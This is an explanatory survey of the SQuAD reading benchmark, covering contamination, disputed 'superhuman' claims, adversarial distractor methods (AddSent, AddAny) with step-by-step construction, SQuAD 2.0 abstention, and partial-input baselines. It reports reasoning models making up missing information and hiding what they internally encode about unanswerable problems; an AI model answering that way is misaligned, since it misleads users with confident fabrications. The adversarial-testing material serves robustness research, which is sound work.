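SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which is in the training data of nearly every language model, including BERT. The organisers still hide the test set, but researchers usually test prompted models on the development set, which anyone can download with its answers. A model may therefore have seen the questions during training.

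Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured part of this in *Infini-gram mini*. They built an index for finding exact strings in 46 terabytes of text and looked up 1,000 SQuAD entries. They counted an entry as contaminated if a collection contained at least 80% of its 50-character stretches, with one stretch starting at each word.

| Text collection | Contaminated SQuAD entries |
|---|---|
| The Pile (text up to 2020) | 2.8% |
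| DCLM-baseline (text up to 2022) | 40.1% |
| Common Crawl, first 2025 crawl tested | 2.7% |
| Common Crawl, second 2025 crawl tested | 33.0% |

The 40.1% rate was the highest among the 24 benchmarks checked. The two Common Crawl figures differ greatly even though the crawls come from the same few months. Possibly only one crawl included a site with copies of the old Wikipedia text or of the dataset.

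For reading tasks, though, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage, not the question and answer. Having seen the passage before is a fairly small advantage, since the test supplies it anyway. These figures do not measure how often a model had already seen the question with its answer, which would help it much more.

A model that had memorised the answers should be able to give them without the passage. When ChatGPT was tested this way in 2023, its EM, F1 and precision on SQuAD 1.1 were all about 2. This is only weak evidence against wholesale memorisation, because a chatbot may know an answer but phrase it in a way that scores almost nothing. The result also may not hold for models trained since. It is well documented that SQuAD's passages appear in training data, but the effect on scores has not been measured.

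### What SQuAD is still good for

Leading laboratories no longer feature SQuAD when they announce new models, most likely because it hardly separates good models any more. EM differences between them may come from phrasing. The range is narrow even among small models. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares a dozen models of roughly seven billion parameters before any chatbot training. Their scores range from 86.0 to 93.5 on SQuAD, but from 37.1 to 73.0 on DROP.

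SQuAD remains a quick check that a small model can do basic reading, and a model that scored 60 would clearly have a problem. SQuAD's format has spread to other languages. In PersianQuAD, for example, the Persian passages always contain the answer, and ChatGPT did worse on it than on SQuAD.

The format has a newer use in checking translations. Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?*, start from the idea that a reader of a good translation should be able to answer the same questions as a reader of the original. Their method, TREQA, has four steps:

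1. A language model writes questions in English about the original text or a trusted translation of it. It can also see the translations under test, so that it asks about points where they differ.
2. A model answers each question by copying a short span from the translation under test.
3. The same model answers the questions from the original or the trusted translation.
4. Another program scores how similar the two sets of answers are in meaning, and the average is the translation's score.

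Extraction is useful here because a model that writes its own answer might fill a gap in the translation with a plausible guess. For the last step, Fernandes and colleagues chose a trained similarity measure over EM and F1.

TREQA was tested on 180 pairs of translated literary paragraphs for which experts had picked the better version. Using GPT-4o and a trusted reference translation, it agreed with the experts on 65.0% of the pairs. COMET, a standard measure trained on human ratings, agreed on 62.2%, five pairs fewer. On a second set, of translated novels, TREQA did worse than asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to list each translation's errors.

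## Did machines beat people at reading in January 2018?

In January 2018, nine months before BERT, Microsoft and Alibaba each submitted a model that scored higher than people on exact match in SQuAD 1.1. People still had the higher F1, which gives partial credit. The models' leads on exact match were too small to rule out chance, and the human score came from crowdworkers who answered quickly for about six cents a question. The results therefore did not show that machines read better than people.

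The table shows the scores on Stanford's leaderboard.

| Reader | Submitted | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft r-net+, ensemble | 3 January | 82.650 | 88.493 |
| Alibaba SLQA+, ensemble | 5 January | 82.440 | 88.607 |
| Human score | | 82.304 | 91.221 |
| Alibaba SLQA+, single | 13 January | 80.436 | 87.021 |
| Microsoft r-net+, single | 3 January | 79.901 | 86.536 |

Both records came from ensembles. A single network from either company scored about two points below people on EM.

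Microsoft claimed only to have matched people, but some news reports went much further. Fortune (2018) ran a Bloomberg story under the headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do*, and Lee (2018) began *Microsoft, Alibaba AI programs beat humans in a Stanford reading test* with "First, they beat us at chess." Both stories said the test had more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, and the hidden test set has 9,533. Ming Zhou of Microsoft Research Asia said that people were still much better at understanding complexity and nuance.

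### How big was the lead?

The percentages correspond to 7,846 questions on which the human answers matched a reference, 7,859 for Alibaba's and 7,879 for Microsoft's. Alibaba therefore beat the human answers by 13 questions and Microsoft by 33.

Another 9,533 questions of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. If a reader has a probability $p$ of an exact match on each of $N$ questions, the typical size of this chance variation, called the standard error, is

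$$100\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = 100\sqrt{\frac{0.823 \times 0.177}{9533}} \approx 0.39$$

Alibaba's lead of 0.136 points is about a third of the standard error of a single score, and Microsoft's lead of 0.346 points is slightly less than one standard error. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the questions come from only 46 articles and questions about the same article tend to be similar in difficulty.

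People and machines answered the same questions, so even a small lead could be convincing if they nearly always missed the same ones. Microsoft's 33-question lead would pass the usual 5% test of significance only if there were no more than about 280 questions on which just one side had an exact match. Microsoft's reader missed 1,654 questions and the human answers missed 1,687, so more than nine in ten of their misses would have to be on the same questions. That is very unlikely, since many of the human misses came from one person's choice of how much to highlight.

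The human lead on F1 was much larger, at more than 2.6 points. Exact matches account for 82.304 points of the human F1, so the other 8.917 came from the 17.7% of answers that did not match exactly, which had an average F1 of about 50. The same calculation gives 34 for Microsoft's reader. It matched the reference exactly slightly more often than people did, but its other answers overlapped less with the reference.

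Microsoft's nlnet ensemble was 0.019 F1 points below the human score on 9 September 2018 and passed it on 26 September with 91.677. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) compares F1 scores and so gives September 2018 as the date when machines passed people. It also wrongly describes the human test as multiple choice.

### Who was the human?

Each test question had at least three answers from crowdworkers. Rajpurkar and colleagues took the second answer to each question as the human prediction, whichever worker gave it, and kept the others as reference answers. Workers were paid $9 an hour, and the suggested pace was five questions in two minutes, which works out to 24 seconds and 6 cents per question. By contrast, when IBM's Watson played *Jeopardy!* in 2011, its opponents were two former champions competing for $1 million.

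The marking also put people at a disadvantage. In *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact gave the example of a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament, which one person answered "Edinburgh" and two others answered "Scottish Parliament building". The first person's answer is compared only with the other two, so it scores zero on both EM and F1. The scoring script compares a machine's answer with all three, so a machine would get full marks for "Edinburgh". A program that copied the second worker's answer to every question would score about 100, while the workers scored 82.3 for the same answers.

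This difference alone could account for Microsoft's lead. If just 33 of the reader's matches depended on the second worker's answer, removing that answer from the references when marking the machine too would have erased the lead. Those matches would have to come from the 1,687 questions that the human answers missed, so the reader only had to give the same answer as the second worker on about 2% of them. Nobody has published the count, but a network trained to imitate crowdworkers' answers could easily agree that often.

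Later in 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues extended the dataset and wrote that testing a single person had probably underestimated human accuracy. For the new version, SQuAD 2.0, they collected an average of 4.8 new answers per question and used the most common one. They suggested that workers spend a minute on each question and paid them $10.50 an hour. In March 2019, a system still passed the resulting human F1 score, 89.474 to 89.452.

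### Four human scores for one dataset

The 2016 SQuAD paper gives a human score of 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1, well below the leaderboard's figures. The paper used version 1.0 of the dataset, and the leaderboard uses version 1.1. The higher human scores were already on the leaderboard by 4 November 2016, when Xiong and colleagues listed them beside their own results.

The revision raised the human EM by more than five points on the test set but by only about one on the development set, from 80.3 to 81.4. Rajpurkar's group noted that Wang and Jiang's network scored about the same on both versions. This suggests a fault in the first version's human answers to the test questions, but neither of the group's SQuAD papers describes the revision. If the human test score had stayed at 77.0, machines would have passed people on EM in July 2017, when an ensemble from iFLYTEK and the Harbin Institute of Technology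 scored 77.8.

*NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a set of questions about CNN articles. For the paper, four English speakers answered 1,000 of these questions and then 1,000 SQuAD development questions, scoring only 65.0 EM and 80.7 F1 on the SQuAD questions. They probably read about as well as Stanford's crowdworkers but had fewer chances of a match, because the researchers compared their answers only with the second group of crowdworkers' answers. The researchers' own network scored 68.5 F1 on the same SQuAD questions, 12 points below the four people.

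Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) wanted a stronger human baseline for *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, because crowdworkers get no feedback and do not know how much detail SQuAD answers usually include. The graduate students and postdoctoral researchers on the team each practised on 500 training questions, comparing their answers with the references. They then answered about 1,000 development questions in the same web interface the crowdworkers used, and averaged 95.1 F1.

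The table shows when a system on the leaderboard first passed each human F1.

| Human readers | F1 | First system above it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, SQuAD 1.0 test set | 86.8 | November 2017 |
| Crowdworkers, SQuAD 1.1 test set | 91.2 | September 2018 |
| Trischler's four English speakers | 80.7 | not comparable |
| Miller's practised researchers | 95.1 | April 2020 |

By the last standard, people were still more than six points ahead in January 2018. The researchers may have outscored the crowdworkers for reasons other than practice. They were more motivated, and their answers were separate from the crowdworkers', so the script could presumably compare them with every crowdworker's answer, as it does for a machine. They answered only about 1,000 questions, so their score could be off by about a point in either direction. XLNet effectively matched it in May 2019 with an F1 of 95.08.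 The highest F1 on the SQuAD 1.1 leaderboard is 95.7, from LG AI Research's ANNA in 2021.

### Was it a test of reading?

Yoav Goldberg, a language researcher at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, objected to treating SQuAD as a reading contest. In a comment quoted by Full Fact, he said that its creators had tested people "to assess the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities". Disagreements like the one about Edinburgh help identify vague questions, but they are weak evidence of how well people read.

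Goldberg was right about what the score measures, but the Stanford group had encouraged the comparison between machines and people. Its 2016 paper cited the gap between its baseline and people as evidence that the dataset was a good challenge, and the group put the human score at the top of the leaderboard. Rajpurkar told a reporter in January 2018 that "the goal has always been to get to human-level performance", according to Valley News, but he added that there was still "quite a big jump" before machines could truly read and understand.

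Others objected that the task was too narrow. In a post reproduced by The Next Web, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that the test showed only that machines can "highlight relevant passages in text". Percy Liang, one of the dataset's creators, said that even elementary-school tests are harder, because they include questions about why a character did something or what would have happened otherwise.

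These objections apply to the headlines more than to the result. When Stanford released SQuAD in June 2016, its baseline had an EM of 40.4. Nineteen months later, Microsoft's reader scored 82.7 under essentially the same rules, with the test answers still hidden. Flaws in the human score do not affect that comparison between machines. Rajpurkar said that before SQuAD nobody could have been confident that computers would ever match people on factual questions about Wikipedia. Stephen Merity, a researcher at Salesforce, called the result an "amazing achievement" but said that calling it superhuman was "madness". That seems fair, since the best programs in January 2018 were about as good as hurried crowdworkers at copying the expected phrase out of a paragraph.

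### Superhuman scores on other tests

The same problems came up with later tests. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten natural language understanding (NLU) tests. The best systems had outscored people on six of them.

On most of these tests, people answered only a small sample of the questions, while machines answered all of them. For BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about passages, the sample was 100 questions, or 3% of the test set. People scored 89.0% and the best of five leading systems scored 92.4%. The standard error of the human score is about 3.1 points, so chance could easily explain the gap.

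Pay and scoring methods for the human participants also varied widely between tests. Workers earned $3.60 an hour on one test and $23.75 on several others. On some tests the human answer was a majority vote of five people, while on another the organisers averaged individual scores. Declerck and colleagues suggested that low pay had lowered some human scores. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the tests differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of pay by comparing them.

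Wrong reference answers can also favour machines. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the reference answer is yes. Someone who understood the passage would answer no and lose the point, but a network could still answer yes because it had learned accidental patterns that the training and test questions share.

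## Can readers resist misleading sentences and notice when there is no answer?

SQuAD 1.1 makes reading easier because every passage contains the answer and nobody wrote the passages to mislead. A reader can score well by picking the span that fits the question best, without checking whether it is the answer. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a misleading sentence to each passage, and the average F1 of sixteen readers fell from 75 to 36. In 2018, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage does not answer. The best system at release was 23 points behind people, but another system outscored people within a year.

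### How AddSent builds a distractor

One SQuAD passage says that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and an ensemble of BiDAF networks correctly answers "John Elway". Jia and Liang's main method, AddSent, creates a distractor sentence for such a question in four steps. Their paper prints only the finished sentence for this example, so the wording in step 3 is a reconstruction.

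1. Change the question, so that a sentence based on it will not answer the original. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with words that have similar word vectors. Here "38" becomes "37" and "Super Bowl XXXIII" becomes "Champ Bowl XXXIV".
2. Pick a fake answer of the right type. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose one fake answer for each. For a person, it is always "Jeff Dean".
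3. Turn the changed question and the fake answer into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules. This gives something like "Jeff Dean is the name of the quarterback who was 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the statement. Five workers each edit it separately, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

The finished sentence is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." With this sentence at the end of the passage, the BiDAF ensemble answers "Jeff Dean".

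Up to five versions of a sentence can survive step 4. AddSent tries them all on the reader and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If $S_i$ is the set of approved sentences for question $i$ and $f$ is the reader, the score on $N$ questions is

$$\text{F1}_{\text{AddSent}} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{s \in S_i} \text{F1}\left(f(p_i + s,\, q_i),\, a_i\right)$$

where $p_i + s$ is the passage with the sentence at the end. If no version survives, the passage stays as it was.

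**AddOneSent** picks one of the approved sentences at random, without trying them on the reader first. Every reader therefore gets the same passages.

**AddAny** adds ten words that need not form a sentence. It starts with random common words and goes through the positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that lowers the reader's expected F1 the most. This requires the probabilities that the reader gives to different answers, while AddSent needs only the answers. A variant called AddCommon tries only common words.

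### How far did scores fall?

Jia and Liang tested the readers on 1,000 random questions from the development set. They ran AddSent and AddOneSent on all sixteen readers, but AddAny only on four, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM. AddAny lowered the average F1 score of those four from 76 to 7, and even AddCommon lowered it to 46. Yu and colleagues later ran QANet on the same kind of test. The table shows F1 scores. QANet's score in the first column is from the ordinary test set.

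| Reader | No added text | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50.4 | 23.2 | 30.4 | not tested |
| Match-LSTM, single | 71.4 | 27.3 | 39.0 | 7.6 |
| BiDAF, single | 75.5 | 34.3 | 45.7 | 4.8 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 80.0 | 34.2 | 46.9 | 2.7 |
| Mnemonic Reader, single | 78.5 | 46.6 | 56.0 | not tested |
| QANet, single | 84.6 | 45.2 | 55.7 | not tested |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 | not tested |

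Yu and colleagues thought that back-translated training data had probably made QANet more robust, but they did not test a version without that data. QANet also started from a higher score. It lost about 39 points under AddSent, nearly as many as BiDAF's 41, while Mnemonic Reader lost only 32. Jia and Liang suggested that Mnemonic Reader benefits from a layer that compares distant parts of the passage, which may help it find all the evidence for the right answer.

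People lost 13 points under AddSent, but the method exaggerates their difficulty. The human answer to each version of a question was the majority choice of three crowdworkers. AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions, so a careless mistake on any one of them lowers the score. Under AddOneSent, which gives people only one chance to slip, they lost 3.4 points, compared with 30 for a single BiDAF model. When the four main models changed from a right answer to a wrong one, they chose words from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

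In 5% of its failures, the single BiDAF network also returned an answer of more than 29 words, longer than any correct answer in the development set. This can happen because BiDAF computes the start and end probabilities separately, so it can place the start of an answer in the original text and the end in the distractor.

### Word overlap and small differences

Earlier research on image recognition had shown that tiny changes to a picture, invisible to people, can make a network give it a different label. Jia and Liang concluded that the readers had the opposite problem to this oversensitivity, which they called overstability. An overstable reader responds to the words that a sentence shares with the question and ignores a small change that alters the sentence's meaning. When asked which city Tesla moved to in 1880, such a reader can mistake a sentence about Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in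 1881 for one that contains the answer.

The pattern of failures supports the view that the models rely on word overlap. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question when it writes the distractor. In a short question, this may remove most of the overlap, so the distractor should be less likely to mislead the model. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of the cases where the BiDAF ensemble kept its correct answer, but 11.8% of those where it failed. The ensemble also did better when the original passage closely matched the question. The passage and question shared four consecutive words in 41.5% of the successes and 21.0% of the failures.

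AddSent's distractors also transferred from one reader to another. Sentences picked to mislead a single BiDAF lowered a single Match-LSTM's score to 32.7, compared with 39.0 for randomly picked sentences. AddAny's word strings transferred much less, and those designed for the single BiDAF left the single Match-LSTM at 58.4. AddSent therefore gives better evidence of a weakness that the readers share, while AddAny mostly exploits the peculiarities of one network.

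### Training on distractors

Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of AddSent, which don't use crowdworkers, on every training question and trained BiDAF on both the original and altered passages. They then tested the model with a modified version of AddSent that uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" for a person, and puts the distractor at the start of the passage.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training with distractors |
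|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Modified AddSent | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training BiDAF with distractors almost solved the original problem but barely helped with the modified one. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid answers like "Jeff Dean". A reader trained on one kind of distractor can therefore score well on a test of that kind without comparing sentences more carefully.

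### Is the test too artificial?

AddSent adds sentences that would be out of place in an encyclopedia, such as one about the Champ Bowl at the end of a paragraph about the Super Bowl. The readers had trained on passages in which a sentence so similar to the question usually contains the answer, so choosing it was a sensible rule. In ordinary SQuAD passages, the rule rarely causes this kind of mistake. In the error analysis by Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, BiDAF chose an unrelated answer of the right type in only 5.7% of its errors. Its F1 of 34 under AddSent is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would fail on normal text.

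But the added sentences hardly affected people, who had not trained on such passages either. Similar sentences also occur naturally in longer texts. Document Reader's developers blamed these for its lower score on whole articles, though better training later recovered most of that loss.

Pretraining reduced the problem but did not remove it. Tran, Do and colleagues added sentences similar to those of AddOneSent in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023). BERT fell from 88.4 to 63.8 F1, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained for longer on more text, fell from 91.5 to 70.5. These losses of 25 and 21 points are smaller than BiDAF's 30, though the added sentences were not the same.

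Search tests such as BrowseComp-Plus give some indication of whether newer language models resist misleading text. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes failed to answer after finding all the key documents. It may have been distracted, or it may not have opened the documents in full. These tests do not separate the two causes the way AddOneSent would.

### SQuAD 2.0

Rajpurkar and colleagues thought that distractors misled readers partly because every SQuAD question has an answer in its passage. A reader can therefore pick the most suitable span without checking whether it answers the question. For SQuAD 2.0, they kept the existing questions and added 53,775 that the passages do not answer.

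Crowdworkers wrote these questions. For each paragraph, they saw the existing SQuAD questions and wrote up to five new ones that were on the same topic but could not be answered from the paragraph. They also had to highlight a plausible but wrong answer in the text. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph does not give, and highlighted "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

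A program can also write unanswerable questions, for example with the first step of AddSent. But when Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested a reader on these questions, it scored 89.6 F1, compared with 67.6 when they used the crowdworkers' questions. They then sorted 100 of the crowdworkers' questions by hand to see what made them difficult.

| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The passage says which work pharmacies outsource; the question asks what they have never outsourced. | 9% |
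| Antonym | An extinction let rainforests spread; the question asks which extinction made them decline. | 20% |
| Changed name, number or date | The passage gives a figure from the third report; the question asks about the fourth. | 21% |
| Mutually exclusive terms | A company waived a charge for some subscribers; the question asks what it gave away unconditionally. | 15% |
| Impossible condition | Troops left a city and came back; the question asks after which battle they left for good. | 4% |
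| Other missing information | The passage says which bacterium caused the Black Death; the question asks who discovered it. | 24% |
| Actually answerable | | 7% |

Half of these questions use either a negation or the kinds of change that AddSent makes. AddSent changes a sentence, but here the change is in the question and the passage stays the same.

### When should a reader abstain?

SQuAD 2.0 gives full marks on both EM and F1 for abstaining on an unanswerable question, and zero for any other response. A reader therefore needs a score for "no answer" that it can compare with its scores for candidate answer spans.

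Devlin and colleagues gave BERT such a score without adding any parameters. BERT's input begins with a marker, which has its own final vector $C$. In training, the answer to an unanswerable question starts and ends at this marker. The no-answer score and the score of the best span are then

$$s_{\text{null}} = S \cdot C + E \cdot C, \qquad \hat{s} = \max_{j \ge i}\,(S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j)$$

where $S$ and $E$ are the start and end vectors that BERT already uses. BERT gives the best span as its answer only if

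$$\hat{s} > s_{\text{null}} + \tau$$

and otherwise abstains. Researchers choose the threshold $\tau$ that gives the highest F1 on the development set. The scores below are invented.

| Question | Best span | Span score | No-answer score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What year is the Bald Eagle Protection Act from? | 1940 | 9.2 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| What did the 1937 treaty prohibit? | hunting of right and gray whales | 6.4 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
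| What was the name of the 1937 treaty? | Bald Eagle Protection Act | 6.9 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 0, the reader answers all three questions and gets the last one wrong. With a threshold of 1, it correctly abstains on the last question but also abstains on the second, which it could have answered. Any threshold from 0.5 up to 0.9 gives the right result for all three. The rule works this well only if answerable questions have larger differences than unanswerable ones, so the threshold cannot make up for poor scores.

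The best threshold also depends on how many questions are unanswerable. Unanswerable questions make up a third of SQuAD 2.0's training set but almost half of its test set, so a reader that follows the training proportions will abstain too rarely. *U-Net* (2018) describes a reader with a separate verifier that estimates the probability that a question has no answer. When the reader was made to abstain more readily, its F1 fell on answerable questions and rose on unanswerable ones, and its overall score improved slightly.

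### From 66 to 93 F1

The best reader that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested was the improved BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo. It scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1, 5.4 points below people, but 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, 23.2 points below people. The SQuAD 2.0 score was closer to the score for abstaining every time than to the human score. The table shows test-set results, mostly from Stanford's leaderboard.

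| System | Date | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining on every question | | 48.9 | 48.9 |
| BiDAF with a no-answer option | May 2018 | 59.2 | 62.1 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | May 2018 | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| F-Net, single (best single entry without BERT) | November 2018 | 74.8 | 78.0 |
| BERT, single | November 2018 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| Human score | | 86.8 | 89.5 |
| BERT-based ensemble from HIT and iFLYTEK | March 2019 | 87.1 | 89.5 |
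| ALBERT, ensemble | September 2019 | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| IE-Net, ensemble | June 2021 | 90.9 | 93.2 |

When the early neural readers answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the span that the crowdworker had highlighted as plausible, as did 46% of people's wrong answers to these questions. The highlighted spans therefore misled both, but people less often.

IE-Net's score is close to the maximum that the labels allow. In the hand-checked sample, 7% of the questions labeled unanswerable did have an answer. If the test set has the same error rate, a perfect reader would answer those questions, lose about 3.4 points, and score at most 96.6.

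### Do readers notice what is missing?

A reader could also do well on SQuAD 2.0 by learning how crowdworkers write impossible questions. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found that 85% of the questions containing "n't" are unanswerable, as are 89% of those containing "never". A reader could abstain on every question with one of these words and usually be right, without looking at the passage. But only 9% of the unanswerable questions in the hand-checked sample relied on negation, so this cue alone cannot explain a score above 90.

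Word overlap is probably a more important cue. Sen and Saffari trained five copies of BERT, each on a different dataset, and tested each copy on all five. The more words an unanswerable question shared with its passage, the fewer of the models correctly predicted that it had no answer. For answerable questions, more overlap meant more correct answers. This suggests that the models relied partly on overlap to determine whether to answer, and the same reliance makes readers vulnerable to AddSent.

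A BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 still scored 49.5 F1 when Sen and Saffari deleted every question, compared with 75.6 normally. This is less damaging than it looks, because half of the development questions are unanswerable and a model that always abstained would score 50.1. BERT could therefore have scored 49.5 by abstaining when it got no question, without using any hidden cue.

The crowdworkers could see the existing questions, which encouraged them to write in a similar style and may have removed other cues from the wording. A reader would then have to compare the question with the passage, though it could still do this by counting shared words.

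Tran and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence that training on SQuAD 2.0 teaches something useful. They trained the same networks on either SQuAD 1.1 or SQuAD 2.0, then tested them on answerable questions with distractors added. Because these were ordinary SQuAD questions, the networks could not benefit from learning crowdworkers' habits in writing impossible ones. At first, training on SQuAD 2.0 seemed to make the networks more vulnerable to distractors. RoBERTa scored 58.0 F1 after training on SQuAD 2.0 and 70.5 after training on SQuAD 1.1.

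The reason was that RoBERTa often abstained after training on SQuAD 2.0. Distractors changed its answer from right to wrong on 24.5% of the questions after SQuAD 1.1 training, but on only 8.0% after SQuAD 2.0 training. On another 20.5%, however, the SQuAD 2.0 model rejected the distractor but went from a right answer to no answer. The benefit of SQuAD 2.0 training became visible when Tran and colleagues removed the option to abstain.

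| Network | SQuAD 1.1 training | SQuAD 2.0 training, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 75.8 |

SQuAD 2.0's larger number of training questions is unlikely to explain the gain of 5 to 7 points, since both versions of each network scored almost the same without distractors. The networks seem to have learned to check small differences to some extent. A single added sentence still lowered their scores by 16 to 19 points, so they did not do this reliably.

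What these models learned may also not carry over to questions that people ask without knowing the answer. Tran and colleagues point out that models that outscore people on SQuAD 2.0 still struggle with unanswerable questions from real searches. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) classifies 800 such questions in six languages. Some had an answer on the web but were paired with the wrong article. Others were too vague to answer or assumed something false. SQuAD 2.0's questions are clear and closely matched to their paragraphs, so they cover only some of the kinds of unanswerable question that a search engine needs to recognise.

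### Abstention in language models

A chatbot can say that it does not know, even though it has no threshold $\tau$ to adjust. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. Together, the datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Their example is someone who asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A response counted as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, asked for the missing information or pointed out the problem. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with people 88% of the time.

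Models nearly always abstained on one set of questions about things nobody can know, such as future events, but almost never did on medical questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed the patient's details. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well on average as the version with 8 billion.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even on mathematics, which the reasoning models had been trained on. These models often made up the missing information, and their written reasoning sometimes included doubts before a definite answer. The researchers suspect that the training caused the drop, because it rewards definite, correct answers.

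*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models encode internally whether a problem has a solution but do not state it in their responses. Tran's networks also left useful information out of their final responses, since their second choice when they abstained was often a fairly good answer.

Prompting can partly help models recognize when not to answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues used a prompt that described such situations, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when they should have, with no significant rise in the share of abstentions that were mistaken. That share would have risen if the models had only become more cautious about everything. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that a prompt can fix the underlying problem. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current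 ones.

Sekharan and colleagues tested newer models on SQuAD 2.0 in 2026, and the judge model accepted most of the models' answers to questions labelled unanswerable. The 7% error rate in the labels could explain this even if the judge was not too lenient. At that rate, about 350 of the 5,010 such questions in the test would have an answer, and a model that abstained on all the others would answer only those. Someone would have to check the disputed questions by hand to find out whether the models read well or the judge was too lenient.

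## How many questions can be answered without reading everything?

A partial-input test removes text from the passage or the question, whereas AddSent adds text to the passage. If a reader still scores well without the question, its normal score does not prove that it uses the question. On SQuAD, readers do badly when the whole question or the whole passage is removed. But they can usually answer correctly with only one sentence of the passage, and often with only two or three words of the question.

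### What a partial-input test can show

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual way to build a partial-input baseline. Researchers keep only a chosen part of the input in every training and test question, then train a new model on that part and test it.

The baseline means little without a comparison with chance, since guessing among four options already scores 25%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, report the share of its above-chance score that a model keeps:

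$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{part}} - c}{s_{\text{full}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{part}}$ and $s_{\text{full}}$ are the scores with partial and full input, and $c$ is the score from guessing. A model that falls from 80% to 50% on a four-option test keeps 25/55, or about 45%, of its above-chance score.

A high score from a model given only part of the input shows that the test contains a shortcut, but a model given the full input may still use all of it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on natural language inference (NLI), where a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They took examples that a model could label correctly without the first sentence, then edited that sentence to change the correct label. Models trained on complete examples still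 used the first sentence and could override the shortcut.

A low baseline doesn't prove that a test is sound either, because some shortcuts need both parts of the input. On one NLI dataset, a model scored 70.1% when it saw only the second sentence, and 74.6% when Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the first. Given only the word "camera" from the first sentence, it correctly judged that "The young boy is crying" contradicts that sentence, probably because children near cameras in the training data are usually smiling.

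### Without the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton tested several reading datasets in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*. In the passage-only version of the data, they paired each passage and its answer with a random question. In the question-only version, they replaced the passage with random words and put the possible answers at random places among them. They used the Gated-Attention Reader for the cloze questions and QANet for SQuAD. The table shows F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets.

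| Dataset | Both | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Who Did What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On the verb and preposition questions of the Children's Book Test, a weaker memory network did slightly better without the passage than with it. Reading the story also added little on some of the bAbI tasks, which use short stories that a program writes from templates. On one task, the network scored 91% from the question alone and 93% with the story.

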